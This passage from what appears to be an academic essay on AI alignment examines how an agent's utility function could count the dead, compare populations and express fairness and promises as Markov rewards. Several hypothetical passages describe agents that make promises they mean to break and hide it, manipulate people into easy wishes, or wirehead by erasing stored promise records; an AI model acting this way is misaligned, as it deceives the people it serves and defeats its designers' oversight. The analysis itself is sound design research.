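| Desire satisfaction, counting only desires she still has at the time | No | She no longer has any desires |
| Desire satisfaction, counting only events that require her to exist | No | He can sell the diaries without her |
| Objective list | Depends on the list | Yes, if betrayal or false belief is bad in itself, since she died believing him |

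Hedonism counts the comfort a dying person feels when someone makes her a promise. An agent that maximised experienced happiness would therefore have a reason to promise dying people whatever they asked. If a promise raised a patient's welfare from 0.3 to 0.5 for her last month, the agent would gain that 0.2 whether or not it meant to keep its word. Its only reason to keep the promise would be that living people might find out it had broken it and trust it less, and it could often deal with that risk by hiding what it had done.

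The brother may have acted wrongly even if he did her no harm. Hauskeller compares wronging someone to remembering him, which we can do after he is gone, and harming someone to kicking him, which we cannot. Heathwood mentions several explanations of the wrong that don't depend on her welfare: the brother broke a promise, violated her rights or disposed of her property without her consent. He also warns that someone who thinks a person must exist to be harmed may think she must exist to be wronged. An agent whose utility depends only on welfare would not act on these other reasons, so its designers would have to add a rule about promises.

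### Reasons to act on the wishes of past people

Luper (2004) claims in *Posthumous harm* that if nothing after death can harm us, it is irrational to care how our reputations and projects fare afterwards, and there is a strong initial case for letting others disregard our instructions about our possessions. The claim about irrationality seems too strong, because a father can reasonably want his children to flourish after his death for their sake, even if their flourishing makes no difference to his own welfare.

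An analogy with space supports taking such wishes seriously. A woman may want her brother on another continent to be safe, even if she will never hear from him again. Her wish isn't pointless just because he is far away, so it is unclear why a wish about what happens after her death would be. Nagel suggested that for certain purposes we can regard time as "just another type of distance". The analogy is imperfect because the sister still exists while her brother is in danger, whereas a dead woman no longer exists when the events she cared about take place.

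Even a follower of Epicurus can see the use of a general practice of carrying out wills, because people live more calmly if they expect others to look after their children and finish their work. Honouring our parents' wishes may also encourage our descendants to honour ours, but this is speculative, and a well-drafted trust would probably do more to bind them than our example. The argument also gives no reason to carry out wishes whose neglect nobody would notice.

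The most serious objection is that past people held views we now reject. More than 100 billion people have probably been born, and about 8 billion are alive, so if everyone who ever lived had an equal vote, the dead would have over 90% of the votes. Many of them approved of slavery or thought the law should punish homosexuality. They may sometimes have been right where we are wrong, which is a reason to read their arguments but not to count their votes. The dead also cannot hear new arguments, so there is reason to trust their opinions less as the world changes.

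This objection is weaker against wishes about a person's own affairs. Parfit suggested that only desires about one's own life affect one's welfare. He imagined sympathising with a sick stranger he never meets again, and thought it implausible that the stranger's later recovery would make his own life go better. An agent with a similar restriction could respect a man's wishes about his burial, letters and promises, and ignore his opinions about whom other people should marry. Most societies already do something like this. The restriction would sometimes be hard to apply, for instance when a man leaves his money to a school on condition that it excludes girls.

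### Records of what people wanted

The agent has to know what these wishes were before it can serve them. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) propose representing what humanity wants as a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement about the future, such as a limit on global temperature. Each entry measures how well the statement agrees with that person's considered will. They leave open whether the dead should keep their rows, and for now they count only the living, as coherent extrapolated volition does.

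Most of this table would be empty even for living people. Konya and colleagues calculate that if everyone on Earth contributed one statement and then spent a whole year judging statements at ten seconds each, they would fill only 0.04% of it. The rest would have to be extrapolated, as would any new entry for a dead woman.

They also set a demanding standard for evidence of a person's will. She reveals it only through deliberate, voluntary actions whose effect on the future she and others understand. Signing a will before witnesses meets this standard well, but complaining over dinner about a greedy nephew does not, and neither do most of the far more numerous messages on someone's phone.

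Even good records of a dead person's wishes can conflict. Franz Kafka left notes asking his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts unread. Brod published them, arguing that he had told Kafka he would refuse and that Kafka would have chosen another executor if he had been serious. An agent that gave priority to written instructions would have burned *The Trial*, whereas one that inferred wishes from conduct might have published it. But the second agent might also excuse almost any executor who wanted to disobey.

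Some of the dead left much fuller records than others. A landowner may leave deeds, letters and a long will, while his servants leave only their names in a parish register. If the agent acted on the wishes it could document, it would serve mainly people who had been rich or literate. People who die in the coming decades will leave far more records, but much of that material will show what held their attention rather than what they wanted to happen after they died.

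### Asking a model of the person before death

Hibbard's design already contains most of what the agent would need to consult the dead. In his final formula, u_d(z_x)(h_d(z′)), person d rates the future z′ by her values at the end of the history z_x, and the rating is 0 if she is dead by then. But he also notes that the method does not require z′ to be a continuation of z_x. The agent could therefore use a history z_b that stops shortly before her death:

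u_d(z_b)(h_d(z′))

This goes slightly beyond Hibbard's definition, in which z_x ends in the present or later. It also needs a broader reading of h_d(z′), which stands for what happens to d and so would normally end when she dies. But in his procedure the simulated person explores the world at the end of z′ before she rates it, so she could look for her novel in the bookshops or see how her children were living.

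The change fits Hibbard's reasons for using present values. Nagel described an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. The injured man is happy, but we pity the adult he was. Hibbard's agent would also judge this outcome bad in advance, because it uses the man's values from before the injury. If those values should count in judging a future in which he can no longer understand what he has lost, it is not obvious why they shouldn't count in judging one in which he is dead.

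Suppose Ruth leaves a wood to her village on the understanding that nobody will cut it down. After her death, the agent considers replacing it with a car park. The nine living residents slightly prefer the car park:

| | Keep the wood | Build the car park |
|---|---|---|
| Total rating of the nine residents | 5.40 | 5.49 |
| Ruth's rating before her death | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Average of ten, with Ruth at zero | 0.540 | **0.549** |
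| Average of ten, with Ruth's earlier rating | **0.630** | 0.559 |

With Ruth at zero, the agent still divides by ten but has discarded everything it knew about what she wanted.

Replacing the zero with her earlier rating would be too simple, though. It would weaken the protection that the low value at death gives to unhappy people, because someone who rates her life at 0.1 might contribute 0.9 once she was dead. A designer could instead keep zero as the highest score a dead person can have, and subtract something when the agent neglects her wishes:

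contribution of a dead person = −w(1 − s)

Here s is her earlier self's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the future respects her wishes, and w is the weight of those wishes. Under the average rule, a death could then never raise the dead person's own contribution, and the agent would still have a reason to keep Ruth's wood. With the ratings in the table, it keeps the wood if w is above about 0.11 and builds the car park if w is lower. Neither Ruth's records nor the residents' ratings determine w. If the agent anticipated this term while she was alive, it would have a reason to talk her into wishes that were easy to grant.

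At two deaths a second, the dead in the counted population would outnumber today's 8 billion living people after about 127 years. One remedy is to let w shrink with time since death. If it halved every 30 years and the death rate stayed constant, the combined weight of the dead would level off at the equivalent of about 2.7 billion recent deaths. But a promise to someone does not seem less binding just because they died a century ago. The case for reducing w is stronger for wishes that have become expensive or that nobody now understands.

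### Whether a simulation's answers are the person's wishes

When the simulated Ruth says she would mind losing the wood, her answer is evidence about the real Ruth. It has no further authority on the desire-based account, which holds that a later event harms a dead person by frustrating a desire she had. If the real Ruth cared about the wood, the simulation may help the agent work out what she would have accepted, such as felling one diseased tree. But if the agent asks about a technology invented fifty years after her death, the simulation will produce an answer even though the real Ruth may have had no wish about it.

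Some philosophers have tried to solve the problem of the missing victim by finding something that survives death. Heathwood discusses Daniel Sperling's immaterial "Human Subject" and Christopher Frugé's suggestion that we continue as abstract objects. He asks whether harming such a thing would amount to harming the person who died. The same doubt applies to a simulation. Pleasing the simulated Ruth benefits the real Ruth only so far as it fulfils what she wanted.

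A simulation of Ruth detailed enough to be conscious might count as a living person with wishes of its own, which could diverge from hers as it learned about the present. Hibbard's agent queries its models about an enormous number of possible futures, so it might create and end a great many such minds to work out what Ruth would want. A model that only predicts her answers would avoid this.

The agent could test such a model while the person is alive. For example, it could learn from everything a man wrote before 2030 and then predict his choices in 2031. If it predicted them well, it could have some confidence about similar choices soon after his death. It would have much less evidence about how he would judge a world a century later, just as testing the tank detector on photographs from the same few days could not show what it had learned.

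### Wishes that people might have revised

Even an accurate model of someone at death doesn't settle what to do when circumstances change. The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined that his six-year-old son wants to ride a roller coaster when the boy turns fifty. If the son no longer wants to when the day comes, hardly anyone would think the old desire still counts. Dead people no longer have any of their desires, so a rule that ignores all desires people no longer have would ignore theirs.

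Heathwood examines several ways to treat the cases differently. One is that some desires, unlike wishes about one's funeral, are conditional on their own persistence, as when someone wants a walk this evening only if she still feels like it then. Yet the boy might have insisted that he wanted the ride even if he later changed his mind, and it would still seem silly to hold him to it. Another suggestion is that we may ignore a desire if the person changed his mind, but not if he lost it by dying. But we would also ignore the boy's desire if he lost it through a blow to the head. None of these rules handles every case, so an agent that relied on one would sometimes serve wishes that nobody thinks it should.

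A more practical approach is to ask why the person wanted something. Konya and colleagues distinguish what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means to something else. Wants of the second kind may rest on a factual mistake. Suppose a doctor in 1890 left money to send tuberculosis patients to the mountains because she believed the air would cure them. An agent could reasonably spend the money on antibiotics instead, since this would serve her purpose of curing patients while correcting her mistake about how to do it.

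The case of the man who left his money to a school that excludes girls is harder. If he thought that girls could not benefit from education, a model of him might drop the condition when given evidence that they can. If he simply wanted to keep them out, there would be no factual mistake to correct. Heathwood mentions David Papineau's suggestion that frustrating a desire for something unworthy is not bad for the person who has it. That would release the agent from the condition, but someone has to decide which desires are unworthy. The more freely the agent makes such corrections, the more closely the wishes it attributes to the dead will match its designers' views. It should at least keep the original wish on record beside the corrected one, so that living people can see what it changed and object.

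## Counting welfare when the number of people changes

The average rule and its alternatives are easiest to apply when every future contains the same people. But an agent that ran much of the economy would affect how many children are born, through the cost of housing, the quality of medicine and its advice to couples. Its designers therefore need a rule for comparing populations of different sizes.

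### Total, average and critical-level rules

Economists and philosophers who study such rules usually give each person one number for a whole life, their lifetime welfare. Zero stands for a neutral life, which is as good for the person as a life without any experiences. If n people ever live, with lifetime welfare u₁ to uₙ, the three best-known rules are

total: V = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

average: V = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

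critical-level: V = (u₁ − c) + (u₂ − c) + … + (uₙ − c)

The critical level, c, is the lifetime welfare at which an extra person makes the world neither better nor worse. The total rule is the special case in which c is zero. Each rule prefers a different one of these populations:

| Population | Total | Average | Critical-level, c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 | **100** | 90,000 |
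| 1,000 people at 100 and 1,000 at 50 | 150,000 | 75 | **130,000** |
| 200,000 people at 1 | **200,000** | 1 | −1,800,000 |

The total rule's choice illustrates what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion: for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living is better. In *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005) proved that this follows from a few mild assumptions once we treat every additional life above neutral as an improvement. Suppose ten people have a welfare of 100. By assumption, adding 1,000 people at 1 without affecting the ten is an improvement. Sharing the same total equally, which should not make things worse, gives everyone 1.98. Raising everyone to 2 is a further improvement. So 1,010 people at 2 are better than ten people at 100, and the same steps work for any other starting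 numbers.

The average rule avoids this, but it counts the thousand extra people at 50 as a loss, although their lives are good and they harm nobody. It can also favour creating someone whose life is not worth living. *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2001) gives an example in which two people have welfare of 6 and −14. Adding a third person at −2 raises the average from −4 to about −3.3.

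A positive critical level prevents both results, but it can rank one life that is not worth living above several that are, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. For example, if c is 30, one person at −30 scores −60, while four people at 10 score −80.

### Hibbard's condition on numbers

Hibbard required in 2006 that the agent have no motive for "a simple numerical increase (or decrease)" in the number of people, and suggested averaging their welfare. Averaging meets this condition if the condition concerns only the size of the population, because a million people and a billion people with the same spread of welfare get the same score. But the score still rises when the agent adds someone happier than average and falls when it adds someone less happy.

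On a stricter reading, adding a person should never make a future better or worse, whatever that person's welfare. No consistent ranking of futures can satisfy this. Suppose the agent can add nobody, add a child with a welfare of 0.5, or add the same child with a welfare of 0.9. If each addition is as good as adding nobody, the two additions must be as good as each other. But the second addition is better, because the child is better off and nobody is worse off.

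Hibbard's 2014 design avoids the contradiction because it fixes the counted population, D, at the time of each decision. But the agent then has no reason, for the child's sake, to prefer a future in which her welfare is 0.9 to one in which it is 0.5. Suppose a couple could spare their future child a painful disease by taking a mildly unpleasant medicine before she is conceived. If they don't care enough to take it, neither does the agent. Once she is born and belongs to D, the agent may spend a fortune treating a disease that the medicine would have prevented.

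People who will live in 150 years are in a similar position, since almost nobody alive today will be alive then. If the agent measures only its members' own happiness, it has no reason to avoid poisoning the soil for later generations. Hibbard reduced this danger by allowing people to rate futures altruistically. How well future people are protected then depends on how much the living care about them.

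Fixing D may also give the agent a reason to discourage births. It can foresee that it will later count the children and share its efforts with them. If this would leave the present members worse off, births lower its current score, unless those members want the children enough to make up for the loss.

### How the dead affect the value of a birth

Averaging conflicts with the zero-at-death rule if the agent counts future people in its average from birth and continues to count them, with zero welfare, after they die.

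Suppose 100 people have a mean welfare of 0.74, which for simplicity stays constant. A child is born, lives for 80 years at 0.8 and dies. During her life, the mean across all 101 people is 0.7406, so the agent gains about 0.0006 a year, or 0.0475 in all. After her death, her welfare counts as zero, which lowers the mean to 0.7327, and the agent loses about 0.0073 every year. About six and a half years after she dies, the accumulated losses cancel the gain from her life.

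More generally, let N people have a mean of m, and let a new person live for T years at welfare u. Over H years, the sum of the yearly means is mH without the birth and (NmH + uT)/(N + 1) with it. The difference is

(uT − mH) / (N + 1), or about (uT − mH) / N

With u = 0.8, T = 80 and m = 0.74, this becomes negative when H exceeds 64/0.74, or about 86 years. An agent that looks further ahead has a reason to prevent the birth, even though the child would be happier than average. A perfect life of the same length, with u = 1, would raise the limit only to 108 years.

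Discounting later rewards can reverse the result. Over an unlimited future, the birth raises the agent's return if u(1 − γᵀ) is greater than m, where γ is the yearly discount factor. In this example, that requires a discount of more than about 3.2% a year. But Hibbard wanted the agent to give the distant future great weight.

The limit of 86 years assumes that m stays constant. In reality, other people also die and become zeros, which lowers the mean, so one more zero reduces it by less. If the agent starts with 8 billion living people at a mean of 0.74, and two people die and two are born every second, the limit is about 142 years. The conflict disappears if nobody else is ever born. People with an average of 40 years left would each contribute about 30 units of welfare over the rest of their lives, so a newborn with 64 units ahead of her would raise the average however far ahead the agent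 looked. The problem therefore arises when the population keeps replacing itself and the agent plans more than a lifetime or two ahead.

Fixing D at the present removes this conflict, because the unborn child is not in the average when the agent decides.

### Counting everyone who has ever lived

An agent that averages over future people also needs a starting point. It could begin with the people alive when its designers switch it on, or include everyone who died earlier. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion people had been born by 2022, of whom 7.96 billion, or 6.8%, were still alive.

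If the living have a mean of 0.74 and all the dead count as zero, the mean m of everyone who has ever lived is about 0.05. With this m, the birth in the example counts against the agent's goal only if the agent plans more than about 1,270 years ahead, instead of 86. If deaths and births continue at two a second, this threshold rises to about 3,800 years. An agent planning 500 years ahead would discourage the birth if it started with the people alive today, but favour it if it included all earlier generations.

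The estimate is uncertain because no demographic data exist for more than 99% of human history. PRB places 55 billion of the births before the year 1, assuming 80 births per 1,000 people a year in that period, and suspects that its total is somewhat low. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* describes 117 billion as far too small. If the true number were twice as large, the simple limit would double to about 2,540 years. It is hard to believe that prehistoric birth rates should affect whether a couple has a child today.

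### The Egyptology objection

A designer might blame this result on the zeros and instead give each person one entry for their lifetime welfare, then average the entries over everyone who ever lives. Killing someone would lower her entry by shortening her life, but the entry would stay in the average, so the agent would need no special value for the dead. The philosopher Jeff McMahan discussed this version in 1981. He credits the idea to Parfit and accepts that it answers the objection that averaging rewards killing unhappy people.

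McMahan also rejected the rule because it would make whether someone should have a child depend partly on how many people lived in the Stone Age and how well off they were. Parfit later made the same objection using the ancient Egyptians. If their lives were very good, they raise the average, so a child born now is more likely to fall below it and, by this rule, make the world worse. Parfit thought it absurd that research in Egyptology could bear on the decision to have children.

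Blackorby and colleagues give a small example with the Greek mathematician Euclid. A parent has a disabled child and can either spend money on that child or have a second child and spend the money on the second. With one child, the parent's welfare is 6 and the child's is 5. With two children, the parent has 6, the first child 0 and the second child 6. Nothing the parent does affects Euclid, but his welfare can change the average rule's choice:

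| Euclid's lifetime welfare | Average with one child | Average with two children |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | **5** | 4 |
| −10 | 0.33 | **0.5** |

The number of past people can matter even if they were just as happy as people today. In McMahan's example, a society can add either 100,000 people at welfare level 5 or 1,000 people at 50. The only people it knows of are 10,000 living people, all at 1. Average welfare would be 4.64 with the larger group and 5.45 with the smaller, so the rule chooses the smaller group. Then researchers discover records of a million past people, also at 1. The averages become 1.36 and 1.05, and the rule now chooses the larger group. An agent following this rule could repeatedly change its choice of which children should be born as it learned more history.

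Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, tries to save averaging by grouping people by when they are born. His rule adds up the average lifetime welfare of each group, so the Egyptians no longer affect the value of a life that begins today. This resembles Hibbard's agent, which adds up a mean at each time step, but Grill includes each person only in their year of birth. If people were included in every year they were alive, an early death could count as an improvement. In his example, one person lives to 80 with a lifetime welfare of 90. If a second person also lives to 80, with a lifetime welfare of 50, the yearly averages add up to 5,600. If the second person instead dies at 70, with a lifetime welfare of 48, they add up to 5,730.

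Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, reply that Grill's rule only changes which strangers matter. A woman in ancient Mexico would still have to consider the Egyptians of her own time, whom she could never meet. They also show that the rule can rank one future above another even though everyone is worse off in it. Suppose two people with lifetime welfare of 21 and 31 are born in one period, and a third with 11 is born in the next. The averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. If the person at 21 is instead born in the second period and everyone's welfare is 1 lower, the averages become 30 and 15, which add up to 45. An agent using this rule could therefore gain by rearranging birth dates, even if that made everyone worse off.

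### Independence of the utilities of the dead

Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, used an axiom that rules out Euclid's influence. They call it independence of the utilities of the dead. If some people are already dead and their lives went equally well in two possible histories, then how well those lives went must not affect which history is better. They proved that, together with certain standard conditions, the axiom leaves only critical-level rules, including versions with concave weighting:

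V = sum over everyone who ever lives of [g(lifetime welfare) − g(c)]

Here g is an increasing function, which may be concave like Hibbard's f.

Their 2001 paper explains why c must be constant, using a stronger axiom under which even the existence of unaffected people is irrelevant. If adding a person leaves everyone else's welfare unchanged, then under this axiom those others can't affect the comparison between adding her and not adding her. The welfare level at which adding her is neutral must therefore be the same in every population.

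These axioms apply only to people whose lives go equally well in both histories. If a broken promise makes a dead woman's life worse, as some theories of welfare hold, the agent must still take her into account.

A designer who accepts independence has to choose c. The rule implies the repugnant conclusion if c is zero and the sadistic conclusion if c is positive. A negative c makes it good to create some people whose lives are not worth living. Blackorby and colleagues proved that, given their basic conditions, every rule that ignores the welfare of unaffected people has at least one of these three faults. They prefer a positive c, which is especially useful on Hibbard's scale because no life can score below zero. Under the total rule, his agent would gain 0.8 by creating someone who lives in agony for 80 years at 0.01. With a critical level of 40, it would lose 39.2.

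A rule that rejects independence can avoid all three faults. One such rule uses a positive critical level for populations with high average welfare, the average rule for those with a low positive average, and the total rule for those with a negative average. But Euclid's welfare then affects the parent's choice again. With a critical level of 2, the parent should have only one child if Euclid's welfare was 10, but two if it was −14.

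A less drastic option is to count the dead but ignore how well they lived. This appeals to anyone who thinks an extra life matters less when many people have already lived. But if the critical level rises with population size, learning that Euclid had an identical twin could change the parent's decision.

The 1995 result also rules out social discounting, which counts later lives for less. The same person could be born earlier or later, and with discounting, postponing her birth might make the world worse even if she were slightly better off and nobody were worse off. Someone who accepts these axioms therefore can't solve the problem of the accumulating dead by discounting at 3.2% a year.

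### Averaging with a large background population

Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that the average rule behaves like a critical-level rule when most people are unaffected by a decision. They call these people the background population. If its mean is c, the average of everyone is

c + [sum over everyone else of (u − c)] / (number of people in the background + number of others)

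When the background is very large, the denominator is almost the same whichever option the agent chooses. The ranking then depends on the sum in brackets, which is the critical-level formula.

Suppose the agent can create ten people at 90 or a hundred people at 60. On their own, the ten have the higher average. But with a background mean of 50, the critical-level formula gives 10 × 40 = 400 for the ten and 100 × 10 = 1,000 for the hundred. Tarsney and Thomas's theorem implies that averaging ranks the hundred higher once the background contains more than 50 people. The past alone contains over 100 billion people, and they argue that counting animals would make the background vastly larger.

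Averaging therefore has a critical level that nobody chose, set by the welfare of past lives. According to PRB, life expectancy at birth was probably about ten years for most of human history. If those years were worth 0.7 each, the average past life contained 7 units of welfare. An agent averaging over such lives would count a new life of 20 years worth 0.4 each as an improvement, since it contains 8 units.

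The zero-at-death rule lowers the critical level further. If the background consists of dead people at zero, c is zero and averaging approaches the total rule. For example, suppose the agent counts 109 billion dead people and can support either 8 billion living people at 0.74 or 80 billion at 0.15. The mean is 0.051 with the smaller population and 0.063 with the larger, so the agent prefers the larger, at least until the extra people begin to die. Hibbard suggested averaging to remove the motive to increase the population, but counting enough dead people at zero restores that motive.

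A defender of averaging could tell the agent to ignore the past and average only over people its choices might still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that the agent would be trying to improve its own future rather than the world as a whole. Its goal would also be different at each point in time. In their example, an agent first chooses whether to create someone with welfare 0 who will be gone by the next decision, or someone with welfare −1 who will live through the following period. Its successor then chooses whether to create three people with welfare 5 or one person with welfare 6, and averages only over people alive from then on.

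If the person at 0 has lived and died, the successor creates the one person at 6. If the person at −1 is present, it creates the three people, because the average including her is 3.5, compared with 2.5 for the other option. The earlier agent prefers an average of 3.5 to the average of 3 it would get from the people at 0 and 6, so it creates the person at −1, whose life is not worth living, to influence its successor. Both agents would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5. Hibbard's agent can also conflict with its later self, because it sets D again at every update and each new D gives it a somewhat different goal.

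## Whether a single reward signal can express these goals

Even if people settled every moral question about whose welfare counts, how to combine it, and what the living owe the dead, a designer would still have to write the answer as a reward. According to Sutton's reward hypothesis, every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that an agent receives over time, so this would always be possible.

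### When the reward hypothesis is true

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals fit the hypothesis. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history is the full sequence of what an agent observes and does. The ranking also has to cover gambles between histories. It must be complete and transitive, and it must meet two further conditions:

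- Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than the same gamble between B and C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Any ranking that meets these conditions has a utility function, u. The designer can then reward each step by the amount of utility it adds:

reward for a step = u(history including the step) − u(history before the step)

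These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so the hypothesis is true in this broad sense. But calculating the rewards may require a perfect memory of everything that has happened.

RL agents usually use a Markov reward, which depends only on the present state and action. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward can express a goal if and only if the goal also meets a fifth condition. Roughly, adding the same step to the beginning of two histories must not change which one is preferred, and it must shrink the difference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. A goal breaks this condition if what happened yesterday changes what is best today, as is often the case with fairness.

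### Two gifts to Ann and Bob

Suppose an agent is in a single unchanging state, and at each of two steps it gives one unit of something good to Ann or Bob. A Markov reward can only assign one number, a, to giving the unit to Ann and another, b, to giving it to Bob. Without discounting, the possible returns are

2a, a + b, 2b

The value of sharing is the average of the other two values, so sharing can never be strictly best. If a equals b, all the choices tie. Otherwise the agent gives both units to the same person. Discounting doesn't change this, because the agent still does best by choosing the larger reward twice.

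Concave weighting of lifetime totals gives a different answer. With the square root, sharing scores √1 + √1 = 2, while giving both units to one person scores √2 + √0 = 1.41. To express this preference, the designer can add a record of past gifts to the state and reward each gift by how much it raises the sum of the square roots:

| Gifts | First reward | Second reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
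| Ann, then Ann | 1 | 0.41 | 1.41 |
| Ann, then Bob | 1 | 1 | **2** |
| Bob, then Ann | 1 | 1 | **2** |
| Bob, then Bob | 1 | 0.41 | 1.41 |

If the state shows which step it is but not who received the first unit, the designer can favour giving to Ann first and Bob second. But no reward can make both ways of sharing better than both ways of not sharing, because the two pairs always have the same total return. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give an example with this structure, in which an agent must take a different action in each of two states. They also mention a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever that is.

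The difficulty is that the square root applies to totals over time. A Markov reward can easily express a concave weighting of people's welfare at each moment, or the welfare of whoever is worst off now. But it cannot distinguish a world in which the same people always suffer from one in which people take turns. Hibbard's later utility function can distinguish them in principle, because it evaluates histories in the agent's model.

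### How far the limit extends

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) generalised the result. They considered an agent that receives a separate reward for each person, and a rule that ranks the agent's policies (plans for how to act in every situation) by combining people's expected returns. They proved that a single Markov reward can rank all the policies in the same way only if the rule ranks them by a weighted sum of those returns. They describe this as an analogue of Harsanyi's theorem, which derives a weighted sum from certain assumptions about the group's preferences. Their own result holds whether or not one accepts those assumptions, because it concerns what a Markov reward can express.

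A single reward signal therefore cannot express the worst-off rule, rules that count how many people reach some threshold, or rules that put one person's welfare strictly before another's. The worst-off rule has an exception when the same person does worst under every policy. Someone who is already dead and counts as zero meets this condition, but the reward is then the same whatever the agent does.

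This result sets a demanding standard, because the reward has to rank mediocre policies correctly as well as the best one. Making a single policy optimal is easier, since some Markov reward does this for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Skalse and Abate reply that training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward also has to guide the choice between imperfect ones. A designer who already knew the best policy would also have little need to train an agent to learn it.

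Abel and colleagues are more encouraging about simple cases. They found an efficient algorithm that takes a description of a small environment and a set of acceptable policies, and either returns a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists. The course slides *Reward is Enough* cite this work as evidence that finding the right reward can be "surprisingly easy" in some circumstances. Hibbard's case is very different, because his designer could not list the acceptable policies for looking after billions of people. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

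Goals about what people could do are also difficult to express as a reward. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that must always be able to return to its starting point, even if it never does. In one known environment, a designer can write a reward for this by listing the states from which return is possible, but no ordinary reward works in every environment. Heitzig and Potham's goal of maximising people's power seems to be of this kind, since it depends on what people could achieve, and their agent calculates it from a model of the world.

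### Combining people with different attitudes to time

Even adding up people's welfare can require memory if they discount the future differently. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates this with an agent that chooses each day between play and work. Play yields 0.5 for an impatient objective with a discount factor of 0.5. Work yields 0.3 for a patient one with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals:

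| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | **3.20** |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But the next day it faces the same choice and plays again. It ends up playing for ever, which is the worst of the four plans. A household robot that serves an impatient Ann and a patient Bob could have the same problem.

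Pitis proved that the problem is general. If people's discount factors can differ, no Markov method of combining their preferences can always satisfy the axioms of expected utility, rank options equally whenever everyone does, and avoid reversing earlier plans. Multiplying each objective's weight by its discount factor after every step solves the problem. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Working from then on is now worth 2.70 and playing once more 2.68, so the agent works. The state needs only one extra number for each person.

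Under this solution, the impatient objective has less than 0.3% of the patient one's weight after ten days. More generally, an agent that always keeps to its plans continues to serve the preferences it started with, even after the people who held them have died. Pitis objects that the present generation should not have to carry out its ancestors' preferences. He proposes "historical discounting", in which the agent gradually replaces old weights with current ones.

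He tested this in a version of the example where preferences shift over the first ten steps towards occasional play. When the agent kept 98% of the accumulated weights at each step, the original decision maker received a value of 3.198 out of a possible 3.200. The agent played once, worked for 50 steps and then adopted the new preferences. The original decision maker lost almost nothing because she cared little about the distant future. Ruth would lose much more because she wanted her wood to stand for centuries.

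### What it costs to remember

What an agent needs to remember depends partly on when fairness matters. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) imagine 80,000 doses of vaccine for two countries. One plan sends 20,000 a month to the first country for two months, then 20,000 a month to the second. Another sends 10,000 to each country every month. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses under either plan, so an agent that checks fairness only at the end will see no difference, even though people in the second country wait longer under the first plan.

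Alamdari and colleagues also proved exactly when a finite memory is enough. The measure of how well each person has done must take a finite number of values, and a machine with a fixed number of internal states must be able to track it. Lifetime totals that can grow without limit don't meet these conditions, though an agent that runs for a limited time can still store them.

Learning from the totals is harder than storing them. If each of ten people can have any of 100 totals, the agent stores only ten numbers, but these can form 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, combinations. It will almost never meet the same combination twice, so it has to generalise from very different ones. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, proved that the number of possible totals for each person grows in proportion to time, and that a table of their combinations grows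 exponentially with the number of people.

They then trained an agent to distribute two items at each step among ten simulated people, two of whom consistently benefited more than the others. An agent that remembered each person's full total learned to be fair over episodes of up to 500 steps. Over 10,000 steps, it was no fairer than an agent without memory.

Kumar and Yeoh's remedy is to let the past fade:

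remembered total = γₚ × (previous remembered total) + present benefit

If γₚ is below 1, the remembered total has a fixed upper limit however long the agent runs. Agents with this kind of memory learned fair policies even over 10,000 steps. With γₚ = 0.99, a past benefit loses half its influence after 69 steps, and with γₚ = 0.9 after about seven.

Letting the agent's memory of past benefits fade may be fairer in some cases. Kumar and Yeoh describe Alice, who receives benefits alone for ten steps before Bob arrives. With perfect memory, the agent may give almost everything to Bob until he catches up. An agent that equalised lifetime totals would similarly favour a newborn over everyone else for decades. But with fading memory, the agent would also disregard an old injustice simply because it was old.

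Another algorithm, from Alamdari and colleagues, makes learning more efficient without forgetting anything. For each real experience, it works out what would have happened if the agent had remembered different totals, then learns from these imaginary cases too. In a simulated doughnut shop with five customers and 100 steps, it achieved higher welfare than the other learning methods they tried.

### Storing promises to the dead

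Suppose a dying woman asks the agent to burn her diaries, and it promises to do so. In another possible history, she never mentions them. A year later in both histories, she is dead, the diaries are in a drawer, and a collector has offered to buy them. If the state contains only these facts, a Markov reward function must give the agent the same reward for selling the diaries in either history. So if people decide that promises to the dead are binding, the state has to include the promise.

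Promises are easier to store than lifetime totals. The agent needs to record only whether each promise is outstanding, kept or broken, so a limited number of promises meets Alamdari and colleagues' condition for finite memory. A fading memory suits promises badly, though. If the agent's memory kept 99% of its strength each year, a promise would lose half its weight in 69 years, possibly before a trust for someone's grandchildren was due to pay out.

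The record also gives the agent a new way to wirehead. If the reward depends on a stored list of promises, the agent can erase an entry and sell the diaries without penalty. Hibbard's method of evaluating histories in the agent's model should remove the motive to erase entries, because the agent would foresee a history in which it made a promise, deleted the record and broke its word. A designer could also keep the list where the agent can't alter it.

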